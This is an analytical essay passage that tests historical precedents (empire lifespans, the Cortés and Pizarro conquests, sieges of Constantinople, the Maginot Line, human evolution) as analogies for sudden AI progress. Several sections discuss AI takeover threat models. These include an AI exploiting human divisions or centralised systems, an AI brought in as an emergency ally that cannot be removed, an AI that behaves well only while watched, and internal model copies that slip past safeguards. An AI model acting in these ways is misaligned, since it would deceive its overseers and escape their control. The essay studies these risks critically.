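The disagreement between the second and third columns of forecasts may come from what each researcher counted. Scheffer and colleagues used 324 states from a database that one of them, Luke Kemp, compiled, and checked the result against a second database of 291 societies. One of the inclusion rules in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) is that a state's institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That is a reasonable definition of a state, but it leaves out new kingdoms that fell apart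 when their founder died, so it makes young states look safer than they were. The second database gave a similar pattern, which counts against this explanation unless that database also misses short-lived states.

Kemp acknowledges other limits in the data. An "end" may be a true collapse, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire. The dates are rough expert opinion and often stand for a process that took decades, like the fall of the Bronze Age states around 1177 BC. A table of lifespans can make an ending look sudden only because it gives a single date.

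Neither finding gives much support to the view that the present order is safe because it has outlasted so many predictions of its end. On Ciliberti's figures, an empire has about a 3 per cent chance of ending in any decade, however long it has already lasted. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, the statistician John Haywood reports a similar pattern for Chinese emperors. Over more than two thousand years, their reigns seem to have ended at a constant rate, whatever tensions had built up, and half were over within ten years.

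Visible decline might be a better warning of collapse than age. Ciliberti measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted more than about three centuries usually shrank before they ended, while shorter-lived ones grew to their largest size and stayed there until they fell. If empires end at a constant rate, about 63 per cent end before reaching the average age, so on this measure most would have fallen without shrinking first. The measure is crude, though, and would miss the loss of a few provinces or an empty treasury.

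Another possible sign is slow recovery, since systems close to a sudden shift often take longer to recover from disturbances. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes how archaeologists found this pattern among the Pueblo farmers of the American south-west, who went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. This would be a warning, but a farmer in 1140 would have needed four centuries of records to notice it.

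### Forecasting instability two years ahead

Political scientists have had some success with shorter forecasts. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues studied 141 episodes of civil war, mass killing and violent or undemocratic regime change between 1955 and 2003. For 117 of these, they compared the country's condition two years beforehand with that of three stable countries in the same region and year. A model with four variables distinguished the two groups more than 80 per cent of the time. The most useful variable was the type of regime, and the others were infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities.

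That accuracy is good, but instability began in only 1.9 per cent of the roughly 7,500 country-years in the data (a country-year is one country observed for one year). If the model were right 80 per cent of the time about stable and unstable cases alike, then out of 1,000 country-years it would flag 15 of the 19 that led to instability, along with 196 that did not. Only about 7 per cent of the flagged cases would lead to instability. The list would still be valuable to a government with limited money for aid or diplomacy, because a flagged country would be about fifteen times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one.

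Professionals have used such models for years. Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, reports about the same accuracy for two-year forecasts by the US government's Political Instability Task Force, which funded the research by Goldstone and colleagues. It also reports that the best amateur forecasters do about as well. More recent models, such as those in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021), still forecast only one or two years ahead.

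However, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model of Goldstone and colleagues has been less accurate in more recent years, and not only because it missed the Arab uprisings of 2011. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

Goldstone and colleagues also excluded peaceful transitions to democracy, so the break-up of the Soviet Union counts as an episode but several of the revolutions of 1989 do not. Their model was therefore never meant to predict those revolutions, which people cite most often as an example of a collapse that came without warning.

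### Cortés and Pizarro

The decisive force in a conquest comes from outside, so a country's own history may hold no sign of it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires to argue that a small group with modest advantages in information and coordination can take over a civilisation, and that a superintelligence could do so more easily. Daniel Kokotajlo has used the same two conquests, but cautions that they prove nothing about AI.

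Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove him out and killed several hundred of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. Cortés came back in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. They took the city after a siege of about eleven weeks. Miller mentions the alliances but also says that a "tiny coalition" changed the course of a civilisation, although the coalition was tiny only if the local allies are not counted.

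Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in one afternoon in November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, which followed the death of their father, perhaps from a European disease that had spread ahead of the Europeans. Several peoples whom the Incas had conquered then sided with the Spaniards. Inca rulers held out in the mountains until 1572, so the conquest took forty years.

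Disease weakens the analogy with AI, because smallpox killed people without any planning by Cortés. The role of his allies shows that the Spaniards did not win by superior cunning alone, but it also suggests that a newcomer with few resources of its own could win by joining an existing conflict. On this reading, the danger from a power-seeking AI would depend at least as much on human divisions as on how clever the AI was.

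Other expeditions with the same weapons failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and four survived. In southern Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land for more than two centuries afterwards. They had no emperor to capture and no subject peoples waiting to rebel. If having both made the Aztecs and Incas vulnerable, we should worry most about an AI that could gain control of a highly centralised system.

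Spanish ships had already reached the Maya coast in 1517 and the Aztecs' own coast in 1518. The first expedition lost a large part of its men in a fight with the Maya, and the second traded and left. Anyone who judged the danger from the Spanish by these expeditions would have badly underestimated it, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a close precursor may have very little effect.

### Fallen empires as reassurance

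Westenberg (2026), in *The empire always falls*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from fallen powers. A Roman in AD 117 could hardly have imagined the world without the empire, and British administrators in 1900 thought their empire was permanent. Westenberg thinks commentators make the same mistake when they assume that AI companies will keep progressing in a straight line until AI has replaced all human work.

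The warning about companies is well supported. Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, had about half of the American smartphone market in 2007, and Nokia had about 40 per cent of the world market for mobile phones at its peak. Both lost their position within a few years. But they lost it to better phones, and smartphones kept spreading faster than ever, so the fall of a leading firm does not mean that its technology will stall. If each of five leading AI companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its place each year, the chance that all five had lost theirs after ten years would be only about 12 per cent, and others would presumably have taken over.

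Westenberg's Roman was also right for a very long time. After AD 117, the western empire lasted another 359 years and the eastern one more than 1,300. Somebody who expected Rome to fall soon would have been wrong in AD 117 and still wrong two generations later.

According to Westenberg, straight-line projections are the most reliably wrong predictions in the history of forecasting. Most of them do fail over a long enough period, but they can fail in either direction. The thousand-year trend in explosives broke in 1945 because the next weapon was thousands of times more powerful, and the slow growth of farming economies gave way to faster industrial growth. Knowing only that a trend will break is therefore no reason to expect it to break downwards. Westenberg also relies on a projection, predicting the fall of the next empire from the fall of every past one.

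Miller and Westenberg even use the same empire. Miller cites the East India Company's rise from a trading firm to the ruler of much of India as a model for how AI might take control, and Westenberg cites the end of British rule as a reason to doubt that anyone's control is permanent. Almost any empire could be used for either argument, because an empire that fell must first have risen, usually at someone else's expense. An AI that seized power and lasted only as long as the average empire in Ciliberti's data would still rule for about three hundred years.

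### What carries over to technology

The revolutions of 1989 do fairly well on the five-part test of a precedent. The facts are well documented, and Kuran's account of the cause is plausible. China, where the regime survived, suggests a further condition, that the government can't or won't use force. Because of how people choose the 1989 case, it is useless as evidence of how often sudden breaks happen, but it could still be a good model of how they happen if technological change has the same cause.

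Most technical progress does not depend on hidden preferences, as the political collapses in East Germany and Czechoslovakia did. In Leipzig and Prague, whether people joined a protest depended on how many others were already protesting, and outsiders could not see how many each person needed. The range of an aeroplane in 1918 did not depend on how many other aeroplanes had crossed the Atlantic, and engineers were not hiding it. They could measure how much more range a crossing required.

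The analogy is closer for decisions about whether to use a technology. Firms may put off adopting something until enough competitors have, and Granovetter suggested applying his model to innovations. Ten firms with thresholds from 0 to 9 would behave like the ten protesters. Low adoption could then hide a readiness to change quickly, which is a reason for some doubt about forecasts that extend past adoption rates. The model doesn't fit the electric motor very well, though, because the delay came from redesigning factories, not from firms waiting for others to go first. Public support for strict AI laws could also grow as the model describes, if many people privately favour them but think hardly anyone else does.

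Kuran's model applies most closely to AI in Yudkowsky's example of a system that behaves well only because its operators would catch it if it did not. Its good behaviour would reveal about as much about its aims as a citizen's cheering at the parade reveals about his opinion of the regime. The comparison explains why a record of good behaviour might mislead, but we would need evidence about AI systems to conclude that a particular one has aims to hide.

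The research on lifespans is harder to apply to technological change, because it concerns states rather than trends or ways of life. Gott's rule, however, applies to anything with an age. Output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily for about 150 years, so the rule gives a 6 per cent chance that this steady growth will end within the next ten years. But people who expect AI to end it say that the present is special because machines are starting to do the work of researchers. They may be wrong, but the rule can't show that, because it assumes that the present is not special.

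Forecasts like those of Goldstone and colleagues avoid that problem because they use measured differences between countries instead of an assumption about the observer. The researchers could make them only because they had more than a hundred crises to learn from, and even then the pattern changed within a few decades. Nobody could fit the same kind of model to the arrival of superhuman AI, which has not happened yet.

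## Fortifications that failed and fortifications that held

People who warn of sudden change often compare it to a wall that protects a city for centuries until one day it falls. The Berlin Wall doesn't fit this comparison well, because border guards opened its gates. The usual military examples are Constantinople, the castles of Renaissance Italy, the Great Wall of China and France's Maginot Line. Of these, the Italian castles are the only case where attackers won quickly by knocking down walls.

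### Constantinople

Constantinople's land walls dated from the fifth century and ran for about four miles across the city's peninsula. A moat protected an outer wall and, behind it, an inner wall up to 6 metres thick. That thickness made the inner wall practically immune to catapults, according to the historian Bret Devereaux (2021) in *Collections*. No army broke through the land walls for about a thousand years.

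The city still fell several times. In 1081 a rebel general got in by bribing the foreign mercenaries who guarded a tower. In April 1204 the soldiers of the Fourth Crusade attacked the lower sea walls along the harbour from Venetian ships. The Venetians had captured part of the same walls the previous summer, so the defenders had added timber storeys to the towers. The first assault failed. Three days later the crusaders came back with their ships tied in pairs, so that two could attack each tower, and took the city. In 1261 a small Byzantine force won it back at night while most of the garrison was away. The land walls' excellent record therefore does not mean that the people inside them were safe for a thousand years.

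The Byzantines also had plenty of warning before 1453. An Ottoman army with cannon had besieged the city in 1422 without taking it. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Final Siege and Fall of Constantinople (1453)* describes how Sultan Mehmed II built a fortress on the European shore of the Bosphorus in about four months in 1452. That November, one of its guns sank a Venetian ship. *The Art of Renaissance Warfare*, by Stephen Turnbull, describes the fall as long foreseen. The Byzantines had repaired the walls after 1422 but never adapted them to cannon, probably because they couldn't afford to. A gun-maker named Urban offered to work for the emperor, who could not meet his price, and Mehmed paid him four times that amount.

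Mehmed's guns bombarded the land walls for 55 days, firing about 5,000 shots and using some 55,000 pounds of gunpowder. That is about 90 shots a day, with an average of 11 pounds of powder each. Urban's largest gun threw stone balls weighing over half a ton, so most of the shots must have come from much smaller weapons. The guns brought down a tower in April, but the defenders held the gap until 29 May, according to History of War's *Siege and fall of Constantinople, 2 April-29 May 1453*.

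The attackers outnumbered the defenders by about ten to one. Historians usually put the defenders at around 7,000, or roughly one man for every three metres of the city's whole circuit. They had too few men to hold both land walls, so they manned only the outer one. Mehmed stretched them further by dragging some eighty ships overland into the harbour, which they had closed with a floating barrier. In the last assault, a shot wounded Giovanni Giustiniani, the Genoese commander at the most dangerous point, and his troops left with him. *Bar the Kerkoporta!* (2010) quotes another story from Steven Runciman's history of the siege, in which the defenders had reopened a small, forgotten gate for raids. Turkish soldiers supposedly got in through it, but only one chronicler of the time mentions this, and he wasn't there.

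Historians disagree about how much the guns mattered. The Greek historian Kritovoulos, who worked for Mehmed, wrote that the tunnels under the walls had been a waste of money because cannon decided everything, as the online library Ellopos recounts. In Greek Reporter's *Why Constantinople's Fall Was Not Inevitable* (2026), Anthony Kaldellis agrees that the bombardment made the difference, but he calls the result "very, very close" and thinks the final assault was a last-ditch effort by a sultan whose court had begun to doubt him. Marios Philippides and Walter Hanak conclude that the fall had little to do with gunpowder, according to Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Siege and the Fall of Constantinople in 1453* (2012). They attribute it to Mehmed's willingness to try one method after another and to the defenders' loss of Giustiniani.

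These views are closer than they look. The guns were probably necessary, because without them Mehmed's infantry would have had to climb walls that had stopped every earlier army. But they were clearly not sufficient, because the infantry still failed for weeks with their help. Three years later, Mehmed took the same army and the same kind of guns to Belgrade and lost, even though the guns broke the walls.

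Gabor Agoston (2013), in *War-Winning Weapons?*, adds that castles in this period usually surrendered because they ran out of food, men or hope of relief, regardless of the damage from guns. Kelly DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, objects to a similar habit among historians of the English longbow, who had long credited that one weapon with winning battles. The atomic bomb, by contrast, is one of the few weapons in history that could destroy a city largely on its own.

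If the result was as close as Kaldellis describes, the city's fall should also seem less surprising. Mehmed ordered four general assaults. If each had a one-in-four chance of success (an invented figure), the city had a 68 per cent chance of falling by the fourth. Yet someone who had watched the first three fail would probably have felt reassured.

### Cannon and the bastion

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* asks readers to imagine living in Constantinople in 1400. Someone there who judged guns by what they had already done would not have worried much. Clifford Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, writes that siege guns of that time could do little more than knock in the roofs of towers. Europeans had used guns since the 1320s. At Berwick in 1333, English gunners destroyed houses and churches, but the town held out until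 its food was nearly gone.

Large guns improved in several ways between about 1400 and 1430. Gun-makers lengthened the barrels from about one to one and a half times the width of the ball to three times or more, so the burning powder pushed the ball for longer and it left the gun faster. A ball's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a 40 per cent increase in speed roughly doubles the energy. Powder-makers began to form gunpowder into grains, which some gunners said made it three times as powerful. Longer barrels also made loading much simpler. Before that, a master gunner who fired his bombard three times in one day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome, because people thought the devil must have helped him. The price of guns fell by about a third.

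Sieges changed abruptly. Rouen held out for nearly six months in 1418 and 1419 until its people starved. Harfleur resisted an English siege for more than three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French in 1449 after a 17-day bombardment. The two sieges of Harfleur are not quite comparable, because the English had weaker artillery. Even so, the French captured about a hundred strongpoints in 1450, including several that had earlier held out for months.

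Repairs may explain why modest improvements in guns had such a large effect. Suppose the defenders can rebuild ten metres of wall each night, and the attackers need a gap of 30 metres. Guns that knock down nine metres a day never make a lasting gap. Guns that knock down 11 metres a day make the gap in a month, and at 20 metres a day they make it in three days. So even if guns improve gradually, sieges can change abruptly from hopeless to very short.

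King Charles VIII of France brought his guns to Italy in 1494, when he marched south to claim Naples. His army reached the fortress of Mordano on 19 October and sacked it the next day, although people might have expected it to hold out for weeks. Florence's ruler, Piero de' Medici, then surrendered several strong fortresses that nobody had attacked. Other evidence suggests the guns were less overwhelming than these events imply. *The Romagna campaign of 1494* stresses how inept the Italian forces were, and Agoston notes that the French ran short of iron cannonballs at Castelnuovo in Naples. The Italians had also had more than forty years to learn from the use of guns in Normandy and Constantinople.

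China, where people had used gunpowder weapons for longer than anywhere else, had no such shock. European castle walls were tall and thin because their builders mainly feared ladders. Many Chinese city walls had a thick core of packed earth, which absorbed cannonballs without shattering. Whether cannon caused a sudden collapse of defences therefore depended on what people had built centuries earlier for other reasons.

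Italian engineers found a similar solution. They built low, thick walls of earth, faced them with brick or stone, and added pointed bastions. An old tower left some ground at its foot that no defender could hit, but a bastion's straight sides let gunners on the neighbouring bastions fire along every face of it. In 1500, six years after Mordano, the people of Pisa stopped a French assault by building an earth rampart behind the broken wall. Devereaux dates the first mature bastion forts to the early decades of the sixteenth century, and Rogers thinks they restored the defence's advantage between the 1520s and the 1540s. The Spanish siege of Ostend, which began in 1601, lasted more than three years.

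So attackers had the advantage for about a century after the new guns' first successes, and for 30 to 50 years after Charles reached Italy. Defenders adapted successfully, but too late to help the people in Mordano.

Rogers also describes a feedback loop during that century. Large states could afford guns, which helped them take territory from weaker neighbours and rebellious nobles. The new territory brought in more taxes, which paid for more guns. By one estimate, the real tax revenue per person of central governments in Western Europe doubled between 1450 and 1500, or grew about 1.4 per cent a year. The loop helped to unify France and Spain, but it never produced one dominant power, and the new fortresses weakened it. People who expect a runaway advantage for whoever has the best AI could cite the loop's early stages, though their critics could reply that it did not last.

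### Rogers's bursts of change

Historians had usually described all this as part of one "military revolution", an idea that Michael Roberts introduced in 1955 for the years 1560 to 1660 and that Geoffrey Parker later extended to cover 1500 to 1800. Rogers thinks that a revolution should fit within a long human life. He instead proposes a series of revolutions in which infantry displaced armoured horsemen in the fourteenth century, cannon broke castles in the fifteenth, and bastions restored the defence in the sixteenth. The larger, drilled armies that Roberts had studied came next. Each change upset a balance, and later changes were partly attempts to restore it.

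Rogers called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from a theory that species change mostly in short bursts between long periods of stability. Cannon improved slowly for a century, rapidly between 1410 and 1430, and then slowly again. The burst consisted of ordinary improvements that reinforced one another. If three changes each double a gun's effect, together they multiply it by eight, even though none would seem revolutionary to the person who made it.

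Many historians dispute the importance of technology in these changes. *Early modern military technology* (DeVries, 1992) surveys the early objections, mostly to Parker's work. DeVries and Bert Hall had criticised Parker's dates and his "technological determinism", the idea that weapons alone caused the wider changes. John Lynn attributed the growth of the French army to population, wealth and the ambitions of its kings. Jeremy Black placed the important changes after 1660 and credited the rise of absolutist states. These objections weaken Rogers's claims about how cannon changed states more than they weaken his account of sieges, which rests on dozens of dated examples.

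Rogers's model has a different weakness as a guide to the future. It allows slow change before, between and after the bursts, so it fits almost any history in which the pace varies. Anyone applying it to AI would need to say beforehand how large a burst must be and how soon it should come.

### The gate at Shanhai Pass

The Manchu army passed the Great Wall in 1644 without breaching it, because Wu Sangui, the Ming general at the wall's eastern end, let it through. The rebel leader Li Zicheng had taken Beijing in April and was marching on Wu, who sided with the Manchus waiting on the other side. They helped him defeat Li in late May and entered Beijing about ten days later.

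The Great Wall had not kept the Manchus out before 1644 either. They had crossed it on at least five large raids since 1629, when they reached the outskirts of Beijing. The fortress at Shanhai Pass held, so they went through weaker passes. By the time the gate at Shanhai gave way in 1644, the Ming government had lost its capital, its emperor and most of its money.

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller uses these events to warn about bringing in an AI as an emergency ally. Institutions under severe stress might put such a system at the centre of military, economic and administrative decisions, then be unable to restore the old order if they regretted it. Wu's later history supports this part of the comparison better than Miller's short account does. He rebelled against the new dynasty in 1673, nearly thirty years after he had let it in, and his side lost.

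However, the Manchus already had a state and a large army when Wu opened the gate, and he had little hope of controlling them. An AI system that a government adopts in a crisis would start with whatever access the government gave it. The comparison fits best if the system has already gained power of its own, or if officials give it so much that it hardly matters where the power came from.

In another Chinese case, which ended differently, the Tang dynasty brought in Uighur cavalry in 757 to help recover its two capitals from rebels. The Uighurs looted one of the capitals and demanded heavy payments for years, but they went home, and the dynasty lasted another 150 years. The Uighurs' homeland was far away on the steppe, and the Tang still had an emperor and armies of its own. An official deciding whether to accept such help would want to know how strong the ally already was and whether enough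 of the existing state remained to make it leave.

### The Maginot Line

France built the Maginot Line along its border with Germany in the 1930s. The historian Alan Allport writes that nobody expected it to defeat a German invasion by itself (excerpted in Maxwell School, *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France’s Maginot Line*, 2025). It was meant to protect France's industrial heartland and push any attack north into Belgium, where the French army would meet it. The French did not extend the heavy forts to the sea partly because of cost and geography, and partly because Belgium was an ally until it declared neutrality in 1936 (TheCollector, *Why Did the Maginot Line Fail to Stop the 1940 Invasion*).

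In May 1940 the Germans did attack through Belgium and the Netherlands, and the best French and British troops advanced to meet them. But seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest just beyond the main part of the Line. They crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the armies to the north. France asked for an armistice within six weeks of the attack. The Germans captured one small, isolated fort in May. In June, after most of the troops between the forts had left, they broke through thinly held stretches of the Line, but the main forts held out. History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review* reports that plaques at Schoenenbourg honour a garrison that handed over its fort on 1 July "without having been defeated".

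Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* lists the Maginot Line as only one of six common explanations for the French defeat. Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* (2000) that the Allies had good reasons for confidence, since their forces were about as strong as Germany's. He says they lost because they failed to recognise the signs of an attack through the Ardennes and then responded too slowly. Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, describes the German plan as a gamble that worked partly because some generals went beyond their orders. He also blames the French commander-in-chief for sending his best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands, which left almost nothing to close the gap at the Meuse.

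In 1938 the French general André-Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which German forces came through the Ardennes and reached the Meuse in 60 hours, about three hours longer than they took in 1940. His superiors thought the exercise too pessimistic and did little about it.

The Line deserves some of the blame, though. In *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, a review of Passmore's history for The Critic, Jeremy Black says that the Line held too many men, although he does not think it was in the wrong place. In May 1940 a much smaller German force kept those men there, when some of them could have formed the missing reserve. A defence can therefore do its own job well and still contribute to a defeat if it uses up resources that the rest of the plan needs.

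### Maginot comparisons in current policy

In December 2025, a New York Times editorial compared the American military to the French of 1940. It was the first in a series about the American military's failure to adapt to modern military technology. Allport's *U.S. Strategists Keep Getting France's Defeat Wrong* (2025) quotes the editorial's phrase "an ancient and familiar pattern". In the editorial's account, the French trusted their wall and ignored tanks and aircraft.

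That version is factually wrong. France had about as many tanks as Germany in 1940, and some French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. The French used their tanks less well, and relied on telephones and messengers when the Germans had radios. The lesson for an army now buying drones and AI, if there is one, is that new equipment may not be enough. The editorial's complaint about the American military may still be right, but only facts about that military could support it.

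The European Union's planned drone defences have drawn the same comparison. The think tank MCC Brussels titled its report on them *A twenty-first century maginot line?*. In War on the Rocks, a planner who worked on a related project, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, calls this kind of criticism historically inaccurate because the Maginot Line worked as intended. He is right about the Line, but the outcome in 1940 depended on whether the army could deal with an attack that came another way, and Europe's planners need to answer the same question. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine hit Russian air bases with more than a hundred drones that it had smuggled deep into Russia in lorries. Defences along the border would not have stopped them.

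The Maginot Line comparison could be useful in debates about AI if people named the route round the defence. For example, a company might carefully filter what its model tells the public but give little attention to the copies that do research on its own computers. The filter would resemble the Line and the internal copies the Ardennes, though the filter might still be worth having. Calling every safeguard a Maginot Line adds nothing, since every safeguard leaves something uncovered.

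### Fortresses that held

A list of famous falls leaves out the sieges that attackers gave up. All five of these come from the Ottoman wars:

| Siege | Length | What happened to the defences | Why the attackers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinople, 1422 | About three months | The old land walls held against early guns | The sultan had to fight a rival for his throne |
| Belgrade, 1456 | Under three weeks | Guns broke the walls | A relief force got in by river, and the defenders beat the main assault |
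| Vienna, 1529 | Under three weeks | Mines opened gaps in the medieval walls | Winter was near, food was short, and rain had forced the army to leave its heaviest guns behind |
| Malta, 1565 | Nearly four months | One fort fell after a month, and guns wrecked much of the rest | Troops landed from Sicily |
| Vienna, 1683 | Two months | Mines destroyed parts of the modern bastions | A relief army led by the king of Poland attacked the besiegers |

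Like a list of failures, this list is hand-picked, so it cannot show how often fortresses held. But it does show that the condition of the walls is a poor guide to whether a fortress holds. The defenders of Belgrade and Malta won with ruined walls, while the main Maginot forts were nearly undamaged when their garrisons gave them up.

In most of these sieges the walls mainly gained time, during which help might arrive or the attackers might have to leave. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this on any day, a fortress that can hold for a week has about a 7 per cent chance of being saved, and one that can hold for 60 days has about a 45 per cent chance. Mordano held for a day and had almost no chance. Constantinople held for nearly eight weeks in 1453, and a Venetian fleet had reached the Aegean when the city fell.

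It is hard to judge a defence from its walls alone. An inspector at Constantinople in 1453 should have counted the soldiers and asked who was coming to help. In France in 1940, an inspector needed to know how many troops were in reserve behind the Meuse. Defenders often saw such weaknesses beforehand, but they usually lacked the money to act, as in Constantinople, or did not believe what they had seen, as in France.

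Many defenders also improved their fortifications after narrowly surviving a siege. Vienna replaced its medieval walls with bastions after the siege of 1529, and the Knights of Malta began building the fortified city of Valletta within a year of their own siege. Italy's engineers learned from other people's defeats as well as their own, because the French used their guns to take one place at a time and left many others uncaptured.

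The main limit on using fortresses to reassure people about AI is that someone has to survive a failure in order to learn from it. If a system causes serious harm at one company or in one country, others can study the failure and improve their safeguards, much as the Italians did after Mordano. The takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would happen everywhere at once, leaving nobody to improve the defenses. The history of sieges can't establish which kind of failure is more likely, but it suggests that defenders may need decades to learn even when they have the chance.

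## Evolution: the rise of humans and the major transitions

The other apes have never found a defense against humans, whereas Italian engineers found one against cannon within a few decades. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in the wild today, compared with more than 8 billion humans, although our ancestors and theirs separated only six or seven million years ago. People who expect a sudden leap in AI often cite this gap.

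### Chimpanzees and usefulness

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. Those brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our distant ancestors never needed. Natural selection also adds only a few genes at a time, so a modest addition to something like a chimpanzee's mind must have opened up many fields at once. Yudkowsky notes that no ape got 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. He thinks AI developers may come across a similar addition.

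Christiano's explanation is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. A trait under steady selection tends to change gradually, while other traits can change very quickly as a by-product. For example, someone who takes up cycling after ten years of serious rowing will improve fast, and anyone who saw only the cycling results would think the improvement remarkably sudden. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve more smoothly in AI than it did in apes.

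He also sets a limit on how much evidence the human case can provide. Suppose you start with a 10 per cent chance that intelligence jumps even when people work directly on improving it. Suppose you also think that, if it doesn't, a leap like ours still had a 30 per cent chance of happening for Christiano's reason. The leap is then at most 3.3 times as likely if intelligence does jump in this way as if it doesn't, so it can raise your 10 per cent to no more than 27 per cent. If you lower the 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the limit rises to 69 per cent, so the strength of the human case depends on how believable Christiano's explanation is.

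Yudkowsky calls the reply an argument from ignorance. He accepts that AI training differs from evolution, but says the difference is no reason to expect a smooth curve. In his view, Christiano would need to explain how ability grows as designs improve, and why it would grow smoothly for AI when it did not for apes. Yudkowsky allows that current training methods might improve somewhat more smoothly, because they pick up vast numbers of shallow patterns across many subjects.

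The lesson from evolution depends heavily on why chimpanzees have so little culture. Perhaps a little more would have helped them towards technology, but natural selection did not favour it. The first ape with a gift for language would have had nobody to talk to, so the gift would have brought it few extra children. Alternatively, a little culture may be almost useless until an animal's other abilities are close to ours. In principle, breeders could test this by spending 100,000 years selecting monkeys for progress towards technology. Christiano would be right about evolution if the monkeys improved steadily, and Yudkowsky would be right if they made no progress for a long time and then improved quickly. Nobody can run this experiment, but AI developers are closer to the breeders than to natural selection, since they can improve the speaker and the listener at the same time.

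### Passing knowledge on

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a more specific explanation of the human leap. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in an AI's general ability, too fast for safety methods to keep up. Pope starts from the fact that animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit only genes, which change slightly from one generation to the next.

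Humans got around this when they began to teach their children. Pope assumes that a brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learned were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. This estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection, which is a guess, but the gap would still be huge even if it were far too high. Brains could have improved smoothly all along, but the improvement mattered little until knowledge could accumulate.

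Pope thinks AI has no hidden reserve of this kind, and he compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about car safety from a company that used landmines as hubcaps. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and then deleting everything they learned. Each new large model also uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would add little.

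He does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out new data that teach them useful skills, and either could start a feedback loop. He expects the result to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to test in advance on existing systems.

Pope's explanation of the human leap is convincing, but AI may partly share the same bottleneck. A model that works on a problem for hours builds up notes and partial results, but it starts the next task without them unless somebody has saved them. Developers have begun to change this. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) describes AI agents that store records of their experience and use them to guide later behaviour. If millions of copies pooled what they learned, the result might resemble the start of culture. The size of the leap would depend on how much useful learning AI systems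 now lose, which people could try to measure.

### Three levels of comparison

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Pope are partly talking about different things. The comparison between evolution and AI can hold at one level and fail at another.

| What we compare | In the human case | In AI | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search for a design | Natural selection among genes | Developers and their training methods | Developers can aim at usefulness and plan ahead |
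| The mind that results | A brain that learns for a lifetime | A trained model | People can copy a model exactly, and it starts from what humans have written |
| The effects on the world | Tools, farming, cities | Work, science, power | No abler species was there to help or stop humans, but AI enters a world that people run |

Christiano's reply is about evolution's search process, while Yudkowsky's conclusion is about which minds are possible. Pope's explanation connects a mind to its effects through learning that outlives the learner. All three could be partly right. A sudden increase in a mind's effects does not require a sudden change in its design.

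Even a comparison that held at every level would not predict how fast AI will advance, because nobody knows which timescale to use. The seven million years of human evolution are about 0.18 per cent of the history of life, and the same share of the 70 years since AI research began is about six weeks. The same calculation gives about ten months of AI research if it starts from the first animals, and seven or eight years if it starts from the first primates. The fossil record provides no reason to prefer any of these starting points.

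### Whether brains grew in bursts

If the leap in ability came from a leap in brain size, fossil skulls should show a sudden increase in volume. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), average brain volume in our lineage grew about fourfold in seven million years, from about 350 millilitres to about 1,500 in the *Homo sapiens* of the last ice age. A chimpanzee's brain is about 405 millilitres. Researchers agree on the overall growth, but not on whether it was smooth.

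Their disagreement is part of a wider one about punctuated equilibrium, the theory that Rogers borrowed for his history of cannon. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who proposed it in 1972, thought that most change happens when a small population splits off and becomes a new species. That might take 50,000 years, which is too short for most fossil beds to record but long enough for thousands of generations of ordinary natural selection.

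The theory makes two separate claims, that the pace of change is uneven and that change is concentrated when species split. Critics answered that missing fossils might explain the gaps in the record, and that Darwin had already accepted an uneven pace. In 2007 the palaeontologist Gene Hunt compared about 250 fossil sequences and found steady change in one direction in only about 5 per cent. The rest divided about equally between stability and random wandering. This is good evidence that steady trends within a species are rare, but it does not show how much change happens when species split.

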